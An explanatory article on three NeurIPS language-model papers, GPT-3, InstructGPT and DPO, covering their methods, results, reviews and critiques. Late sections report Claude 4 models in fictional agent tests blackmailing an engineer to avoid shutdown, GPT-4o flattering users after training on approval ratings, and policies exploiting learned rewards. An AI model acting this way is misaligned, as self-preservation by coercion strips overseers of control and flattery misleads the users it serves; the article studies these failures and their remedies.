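# GPT-3, InstructGPT and DPO: three language-model papers at NeurIPS

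## What did GPT-3 show, and why did NeurIPS give it a best paper award?

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, is an annual meeting where machine learning researchers present new work. It is one of the field's leading venues, and its programme committee accepted 1,898 of the 9,467 papers submitted for the 2020 meeting (NeurIPS, 2020). Three NeurIPS papers mark steps in the development of today's language models. With GPT-3 (2020), the company OpenAI showed that a very large text predictor can do tasks from examples in its prompt. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, using human preferences between answers. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO (2023), trains a model on preferences without a separate model to score the answers.

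A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position in a text the network puts a probability on each possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers, also called parameters, that fix its behaviour) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the loss

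$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the network works through a huge general corpus. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset that someone has picked for a purpose. A prompt is the text that a user gives the trained model to continue.

### The experiment

By 2020 the standard way to get a language model to do a particular task was to pretrain it and then fine-tune it on thousands of labelled examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) raised three objections to this approach. Every new task needs its own dataset. A large model trained on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental patterns in it, and its test scores then overstate its ability. And people usually need only an instruction or an example or two to learn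 a new task.

OpenAI had already tried another approach with GPT-2 in 2019, which was to write the task into the prompt and let the model continue the text. The results were mostly poor, with GPT-2 scoring 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. But researchers had found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, and Brown and colleagues guessed that the ability to pick up a task from a prompt might improve with size too.

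To find out, the team trained eight models of nearly the same design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-3, is ten times the size of any earlier model that uses all its parameters on every token. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web, filtered for pages resembling curated text. The rest came from a smaller web collection, two collections of books, and Wikipedia. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training GPT-3 took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.1 × 10²³, operations. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 took about a hundredth of that.

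The team then tested each model in three settings. In the zero-shot setting the prompt holds only an instruction. In the one-shot setting it also holds one worked example, and in the few-shot setting as many as fit, typically 10 to 100, since the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Here is a shortened few-shot prompt for one of the tasks, removing stray symbols from a word:

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
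g!a r.d/e n = garden
w/i.n d!o w = window
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l =
```

The right continuation is "reciprocal". The network's weights do not change between prompts, and the examples affect the output only as text that the model conditions on. For multiple-choice questions, the team computed the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation, usually averaged over its tokens so that long options were not at a disadvantage, and took the most probable option as the answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) now teaches the whole procedure as in-context learning, the name Brown and colleagues gave it.

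### What the models could and could not do

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Its score with one example matched that of a fine-tuned system that could also search 21 million documents. Its results on other tasks were very different.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
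| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 (fine-tuned, with retrieval) |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 (same system) |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 (previous best) |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic; F1 score) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 (fine-tuned) |
| SAT analogies | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 57 (average college applicant) |
| Removing stray symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | none |

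The last row matters most for the claim in the paper's title. Few web pages contain words with punctuation between the letters, and GPT-3 could hardly do the task without examples, so the examples must have helped. Examples in a prompt might teach the model a new task on the spot, or they might only help it identify a task it learned in pretraining. Brown and colleagues left this question open, but they thought the answer varied by task. In their view, translation must be learned in pretraining, while unscrambling looks more like learning on the spot.

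Model sizes differed most sharply in arithmetic. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only half the time and everything else less than 10% of the time. Memorization explains little of this, because the team searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like calculation errors, such as failing to carry a 1.

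GPT-3 failed at WiC, a task that involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "outfitter" can mean a shop or the person who equips a safari. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%, and rewording the prompt did not help. It was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, while many rival models of the time could read in both directions.

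The result best known outside the field was that people could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. The team took 25 headlines from the site newser.com, had the models write articles of about 200 words for them, and asked around 80 Americans per model to judge whether a person or a machine had written each piece. People were right 86% of the time with a deliberately bad model, 76% with the smallest of the eight models, and 52% with GPT-3, where chance is 50%. A second test with articles of about 500 words also gave 52% for GPT-3. The readers had no reason to check facts, and factual errors were one of the better clues, so the figure measures how well GPT-3's prose passes for human writing at a glance.

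GPT-3's scores may be inflated because it trained on web text that could include the test questions. The team had written a filter to remove them, but it had a bug, and retraining would have cost too much. They instead marked every test item that shared a long run of words (13, for most tests) with the training data and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. Most results barely changed. Two exceptions were PIQA, a test of everyday physics, where the score fell by 3 points, and the Winograd pronoun test, which had 132 of its 273 items in the training data. Brown and colleagues put asterisks on both and withheld results on five other datasets that the training data contained almost whole. The check is decent but not conclusive, as they admit, because the unmarked items might happen to be easier, which could hide an effect of memory.

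### The reviews

NeurIPS publishes the reviews of the papers it accepts. All four reviewers of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) wanted it accepted, but they disagreed about what kind of paper it was.

Reviewer 1 called the GPT-3 paper seminal, offered to "fight for this paper" to get a talk, and recommended it for the best paper award. This reviewer found it new and unexpected that a big network can do a language task without fine-tuning. Reviewer 2 was also impressed, but pointed out that GPT-2 had used the same mechanism. Reviewer 4 was much more critical, writing that the gains were "not that surprising" because the model simply had more data, parameters and computing power, and that the paper showed "a lack of scientific contributions and insights". This reviewer wanted to know why scale helps and which linguistic abilities it brings, and was irritated by press coverage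 that treated GPT-3 as general intelligence.

Reviewer 3 wrote that either large models reach a surprising level of reasoning by crunching data, or they don't and the field's tests are too weak to reveal that. The same reviewer called the work "virtually irreproducible by all but a few major players" and asked the team to mention the filtering bug in the main text rather than only in the appendix. Brown and colleagues should have made this easy change, but the conference version describes the check for leaked questions in the body and leaves the bug to the appendix. The longer version that OpenAI put online mentions the bug early on.

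An area chair then weighs the reviews and writes a verdict. In the NeurIPS meta-review of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the chair listed as limitations the lack of reproducibility, the limited scientific insights and a contribution that was "largely engineering". The chair still judged the paper worth accepting for its experiments and thorough analysis, but gave little sign that it would win a prize.

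### The award

A separate committee of five researchers chose the winners. According to NeurIPS (2020), two members read each of the 30 submissions with the highest review scores, along with the reviews and the replies to them. The committee then shortlisted nine papers, which all five members read and ranked before meeting to choose three winners. Besides the GPT-3 paper, the winners were two mathematical papers, one on learning in games and the other on approximating large matrices.

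Under its published criteria, the committee asked whether a paper might endure, offered new and preferably deep insights, was unexpected, and could change how people think. It also asked for rigour without over-claiming, work that is "scientific and reproducible", and an accurate account of broader impact. It chose GPT-3 because it found the result "very surprising", thought it would probably last, and thought the discussion of broader impact might serve as an example to the community.

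The discussion deserved that praise, because few companies had published this kind of assessment of a system they meant to sell. Brown and colleagues had monitored online forums where people trade in fraud and disinformation, and had asked professional threat analysts about state-backed groups. They found no successful misuse of language models since 2019 and judged the threat real but not immediate. They also measured GPT-3's biases. Given the start of a sentence about someone's occupation, the model was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one for 83% of 388 occupations. This bias roughly doubled on their logarithmic scale when the prompt described the worker as "competent". GPT-3 also used words such as "terrorism" more often near Islam than near other religions.

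The committee also looks right about endurance and surprise. Hindsight is fair evidence here because the criterion was a forecast. Prompting with examples went into the textbooks, and InstructGPT and DPO both build on pretrained models of this kind. It is harder to accuse the paper of over-claiming than its press coverage. Brown and colleagues wrote that pure text prediction would probably hit limits, and they named learning from human judgements and reinforcement learning as ways past them. In its press statement, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI was if anything too modest when it wrote that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling."

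GPT-3 did not meet the award's own criterion of reproducibility. Three of the four reviewers ticked "yes" for it, presumably because the paper describes its methods in such detail, but hardly any university could have paid for the training run. The committee's published reasons don't mention the issue. Whether the paper offered deep insight, another criterion, depends on whether a demonstration counts as insight. GPT-3 showed an effect of scale but gave almost no explanation for it, so Reviewer 4 had a point. The committee evidently gave more weight to a fact that would redirect the field than to an explanation. That is defensible, even though it left one stated criterion unmet and another at best half met.

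### Objections from outside

The earliest challenge was a technical one from Schick and Schütze (2020). In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, they got results similar to GPT-3's from models several orders of magnitude smaller. They turned each input into a fill-in-the-blank question that included a description of the task, and trained a small model on a handful of these questions. Using unlabelled text as well improved the results further. This is evidence that a model doesn't need to be enormous to perform well from few examples. It doesn't refute GPT-3's central finding, because their method changes the model's weights for each task and GPT-3's does not. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants one model for everything, though it may not matter much to someone with one task and a modest budget.

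Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made the best-known criticism in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), objecting to the race for ever larger language models in general. Training them takes energy and money, and the people who bear the environmental harm are often not those who benefit. Web-scale corpora over-represent dominant viewpoints and are too big for anyone to document properly. They also argued that a system that learns only from the form of text produces likely sequences of words without reference to meaning, so readers mistake its fluency for understanding.

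OpenAI's own data support part of this. The occupation test shows that the model picked up a skew from its training text, and the news test shows how readily people mistake fluent machine-written text for a person's. The same paper's energy figures support both sides, since training used a great deal of energy but generating a hundred pages afterwards takes only about 0.4 kilowatt-hours.

The parrot image has fared worse as a guess about what text predictors would be able to do. Within two years researchers found that large models handle multi-step problems much better when the examples in the prompt spell out the intermediate reasoning. As *Dive into Deep Learning* recounts, adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer is enough to get decent results with no examples. Later models have gone far beyond anything in GPT-3's test suite. Test scores will not settle the philosophical dispute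 over whether any of this amounts to understanding. Better performance also does not resolve the complaints about documentation, bias and cost, which never depended on the models being weak.

### Were the jumps real?

In its press statement, OpenAI described few-shot learning as a capability that "emerged" from a model ten times larger than its predecessors. The word caught on, and researchers began to speak of emergent abilities, which are absent in small models and appear abruptly in large ones, at a size nobody could have predicted. GPT-3's arithmetic is a natural example, since its accuracy jumped between 13 and 175 billion parameters. If abilities really appear this way, no one can tell from today's models what the next one will do, which makes its risks hard to judge in advance.

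"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argues that the leaps may be an artefact. It won one of the two outstanding paper awards in the main track at NeurIPS 2023, and its abstract appears in the awards post by Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*. It claims that, for a given task and family of models, the leaps come from the researcher's choice of metric, and that scoring the same outputs with a different metric shows gradual improvement.

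Steady progress on single digits can look like a sudden jump in ability when a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, as Brown and colleagues' test did. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its score is then $p^5$, which is 8% at $p = 0.6$, 33% at 0.8, and 77% at 0.95. Counting correct digits instead would show the steady progress. Small test sets can also hide early progress, because a model that succeeds once in ten thousand tries will usually score zero on two thousand questions.

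Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo derived three predictions from this idea and confirmed them on the GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, using tasks on which others had claimed emergence. They confirmed two more in a survey of results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. They also chose metrics that produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

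Making the effect appear at will is good evidence that metrics can create it, but it does not prove that they always do. The abstract concludes only that emergence "may not be a fundamental property" of scaling. The jump from useless to useful is still real for someone who needs a sum done, because that person wants all the digits right, whatever the per-digit curve looks like. But the argument suggests that such a jump could be predicted, given a fine enough measure and enough test questions. It also fits most of what Brown and colleagues had reported. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, GPT-3's few-shot scores rose with size without any sudden break, and arithmetic was one of the exceptions.

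## How did InstructGPT train GPT-3 to follow instructions?

GPT-3 learned to continue web text, and the most likely continuation of an instruction often isn't an answer. "Explain gravity to a six-year-old" could come from a list of writing exercises, so the model might continue with another exercise. Including worked examples in the prompt makes an answer more likely, but few people want to write a dozen examples before asking a question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the objective of predicting web text "misaligned" with what users want, and noted that making the model bigger does not by itself fix this. They trained GPT-3 further on human judgements of its answers and named the result InstructGPT. They defined alignment as acting as users intend, and measured it by how helpful, truthful and harmless the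 model was.

### Learning from comparisons

InstructGPT uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward for it, and changes so that high-reward outputs become more likely. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for the quality of an email. RLHF therefore trains a second model on people's comparisons of outputs and uses that model's scores as the reward.

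Two earlier NeurIPS papers developed the idea of learning from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip looked better. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, were enough to teach a simple robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code but easy to recognize.

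Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. When the researchers trained too hard against the learned reward, the scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less.

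### The three steps

InstructGPT extended this method from summaries to nearly anything a customer might type. Most of the training prompts came from OpenAI's API, a paid service that lets other people's programs send prompts to its models. Nearly half of the API prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement, and most of the rest involved questions, brainstorming, chat or rewriting.

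Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce the answers token by token.

The next step was to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. For each of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between 4 and 9 responses from the models. Ranking saves labour because it yields many preference pairs at once, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. Four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with an output layer that gives a score instead of token probabilities. A 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable in training and would have needed far more compute to use.

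The scores get their meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of one response being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the two responses, and $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

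$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is now the response the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the one ranked lower, and $K$ the number of responses in the ranking. A pair in which the reward model puts the preferred response 1 point ahead contributes 0.31 to the loss, and a pair in which it puts that response 1 point behind contributes 1.31. All the pairs from one ranking go into the same update. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one big dataset instead, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, since the same response could turn up in eight different pairs.

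The last step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 further customer prompts, without human labels. The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates a response, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. PPO also limits how much one update can change those probabilities, which keeps training stable.

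The reward model is only a rough copy of the contractors' taste, and a policy that climbs its scores for long enough will find responses that score well and read badly, as Stiennon's team had seen with summaries. A KL penalty limits this. It is a cost that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, here a frozen copy of the SFT model. The policy's net reward is

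$$r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the reference model. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02. Suppose the policy makes every token of a 100-token response about 10% more likely than the reference model does. The penalty is then about 0.2, and by the Bradley–Terry formula a reward gap of 0.2 is the difference between a 50% and a 55% chance of being preferred. So the leash is fairly long. The whole arrangement needs four networks at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and one that estimates the expected reward), a complexity that DPO later reduced.

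### Side effects and cost

PPO training made the model worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an alignment tax and worried that developers would not adopt a method if the tax was high. To reduce it, they mixed ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text into the PPO updates, using eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated. This removed much of the loss without making labelers like the answers less, and it worked better than a stronger KL penalty. The model still scored below GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the version trained with this mixture.

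Training GPT-3 to follow instructions took far less computation than pretraining it. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one of these is a day's computation at 10¹⁵ operations a second) and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used for pretraining. As Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *Large Language Models*, these figures leave out the cost of collecting human labels, so they understate the cost of the method. They still support the team's argument that, in 2022, money spent on alignment improved helpfulness more than money spent on making models larger.

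### What the tests found

The main test used prompts from customers whose data was excluded from training. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and in 71 ± 4% when a few-shot prompt put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters.

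The comparison measured how much people liked the answers to everyday requests, so the small model's win doesn't show that it was as able as the large one. A good prompt improved GPT-3 considerably, so some of the ability was already there, and the training made the model use it without such a prompt.

Reinforcement learning improved the model, but the choice of training examples clearly mattered a great deal even before that stage. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 did better with a good prompt, the SFT model did better still, and the PPO models did best. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks written as instructions, FLAN and T0. The resulting models were only about as good as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and worse than the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 prompts. Public collections concentrate on tasks that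 are easy to score, such as classification, whereas most customers wanted open-ended writing.

The safety results were more mixed. On closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also did slightly better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, though the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without that request, and when asked for maximally biased language, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

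This pattern is not surprising, because a model that is better at following instructions will also follow bad ones. The instructions OpenAI gave its contractors may also have contributed. They put helpfulness to the user first while labelling the training data, and OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

### Whose preferences count?

When asked a simple question with one fairly clear answer, InstructGPT sometimes said that there was no single answer and listed several. Ouyang's team suspected that their own instructions had caused this hedging. They had told their 40 contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model may have learned to reward hedging in general. This suggests that the choice of contractors can also affect the model's behavior.

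The researchers hired the contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after testing how well they spotted sensitive content and agreed with the researchers' rankings. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, three-quarters were under 35, and the largest groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each. The team wrote that their procedure aligns GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. To check whether the result depended on these contractors, the team had others, who had produced no training data, compare the models. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, which is somewhat reassuring, though they came from the same two suppliers.

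The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high and which matches the agreement among researchers in the summary project. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, but some must be real differences in taste, and a reward model with one score per response cannot separate the two. If 60% of people prefer a formal answer and 40% a chatty one, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the formal answer a score 0.4 higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards formality for everyone.

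Later evidence suggests that this is a real problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025), which won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, collected 25 independent human ratings per example for answers to open-ended requests. Reward models matched the human ratings less well when people's tastes in answers differed, even when the answers were of comparable overall quality.

The evidence is weaker for the paper's more famous claim, that different language models give much the same answers. In its leading example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor involving time, and their answers reportedly fell into just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, a team that includes all three critics of emergent abilities from 2023, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They found one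 dominant image, the river, in 80.5% of answers, and a long tail of rarer ones. They also showed that the similarity test was lenient, since between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas passed it. Some excess similarity remained after they corrected for this, and changing the prompt was enough to make answers more varied. Comparing finished models also cannot show that preference training caused the sameness. None of these three challenges concerns the finding about reward models and differing tastes.

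### When approval misleads

An alternative to relying on unrepresentative contractors is to collect feedback from the users themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and among other changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

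In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, probably made things worse. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

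Testing also failed to catch the sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and overruled them. Measuring whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal that it has learned to please them. A KL penalty does not help much either, because it restrains a policy from exploiting errors in the reward but does not correct those errors.

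InstructGPT's contractors judged answers to other people's questions and had written guidance on truthfulness, so they were less easily swayed than ChatGPT's users by answers that flattered the person asking. This is an argument for using trained judges, even though it brings the narrowness described above.

### Does the training carry over to new situations?

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although over 96% of its training data was in English and very little concerned code. They took this as a sign that the model had learned something general about following instructions. Such generalization would matter because nobody can supervise a model on every task. Their evidence consisted of selected examples, and they claimed only that methods like theirs could generalize "in some cases".

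Anthropic later found a case where such training did not carry over to agents, which are models that take actions on their own. In fictional scenarios that gave Anthropic's Claude 4 models tools and a goal, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this happened mainly because nearly all the data meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat-based RLHF data without tool use. That data had been good enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for agents.

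The team then tried various remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of test scenarios:

- They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar scenarios. This cut the rate only to 15%. Choosing the transcripts by the score of the reward model used for RLHF worked even less well, probably because that model was itself a poor judge of such situations.
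- They used transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.
- They used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These matched the best earlier result with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit.

Alignment training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but training on good behaviour in similar cases helps surprisingly little, and giving reasons seems to help. The experiments come from one company and mostly use supervised fine-tuning, so they do not measure how far InstructGPT's own recipe generalizes. The problem was still unsolved at the end of the year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes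 poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible with what Ouyang's team saw. A model that already knows French and Python from pretraining only needs to learn to answer a request instead of merely continuing it, and this transfers easily. But declining to blackmail someone when no user has brought it up requires moral judgement, which the model may never have practised when it was trained on preferred chat answers.

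### Reception

InstructGPT won no prize at NeurIPS and is not among the 13 outstanding papers, out of 2,905 accepted, listed in the conference's *2022 Fact Sheet* (2022). The committee did honour another paper on training language models, Chinchilla, which showed that a smaller model trained on more text can outperform a larger one with the same computing budget. A likely reason InstructGPT was left out is that its components were not new. The reward model, PPO and the KL penalty all came from the earlier work on summaries, and Ouyang's team described the project as a direct application of RLHF to a broad range of language tasks.

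The blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* predicted early that InstructGPT would be "a big deal", even for people with no interest in alignment, because it performed as well as a model with a hundred times as many parameters. This overstated a result about which outputs people preferred, but the prediction was right. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the third day of the conference. It described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT and had trained it by the same methods, with conversations added to the data.

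Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2022 Paper* (2026) ranks InstructGPT first among the 2022 papers, ahead of all 13 prizewinners. GPT-3 has the most total citations of the three papers, followed by InstructGPT and then DPO, a runner-up for an outstanding paper award in 2023. The papers appeared in the same order, so age accounts for part of the difference.

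## How does DPO learn from preferences without a reward model?

InstructGPT's method is awkward to run. It needs four networks at once, including the separate reward model, and during the PPO stage the policy must keep generating new responses one token at a time, which is slow. The results also depend heavily on settings that take trial and error to find. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that many groups were struggling to build an open version of the procedure in May 2023. Most models billed as "aligned" had only had supervised fine-tuning.

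*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. DPO trains the policy directly on the kind of preference pairs that InstructGPT's reward model learned from, as if the policy were a classifier learning to tell the better response from the worse. The derivation starts from RLHF's objective.

### The derivation

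For a prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward after the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

This is InstructGPT's net reward, averaged over the policy's responses, without the added pretraining text. The average of the log-ratio is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

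If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, the best one would have an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This $\pi^*$ is optimal because the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means $\pi = \pi^*$.

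The optimal policy's probabilities are therefore the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives two responses the same probability. If one has a reward 0.1 higher, the optimal policy makes it $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as the other. If its reward is 1 higher, it is $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely.

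Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it is no use for generating text, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

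The troublesome sum is still there, but it now stands in a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

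Everything on the right is now something a computer can calculate. The last step is to put the network being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjust its weights so that the preferences in the data become as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss, here with each log-ratio written out as a difference of two logarithms:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[ \log \sigma\Big( \beta \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \beta \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big] \Big) \Big]$$

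DPO's loss is InstructGPT's reward-model loss with the reward written in terms of the policy. DPO trains the policy directly, and each policy it tries is already the best one for some reward. For each preference pair, training needs only the probabilities that the policy and the frozen reference model assign to two existing responses, so the policy doesn't generate any text during training.

### Why the language model is "secretly" a reward model

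The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to the quantity

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference model. Anyone with the trained model and the reference model can score a response this way without further training.

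Dropping the $Z(x)$ term loses no information needed to learn from preferences, because adding 5 points to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes neither the comparisons between those answers nor the optimal policy. Rewards that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt therefore produce the same preferences. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every family of such rewards has a member of the form above, so DPO can represent any reward that the Bradley–Terry model can.

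A model that can represent a reward may not learn a good one from limited data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same six language models, using the same preference pairs and loss. The ordinary models compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit models use the probabilities of its specific tokens. The implicit models were usually worse at picking the better response when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

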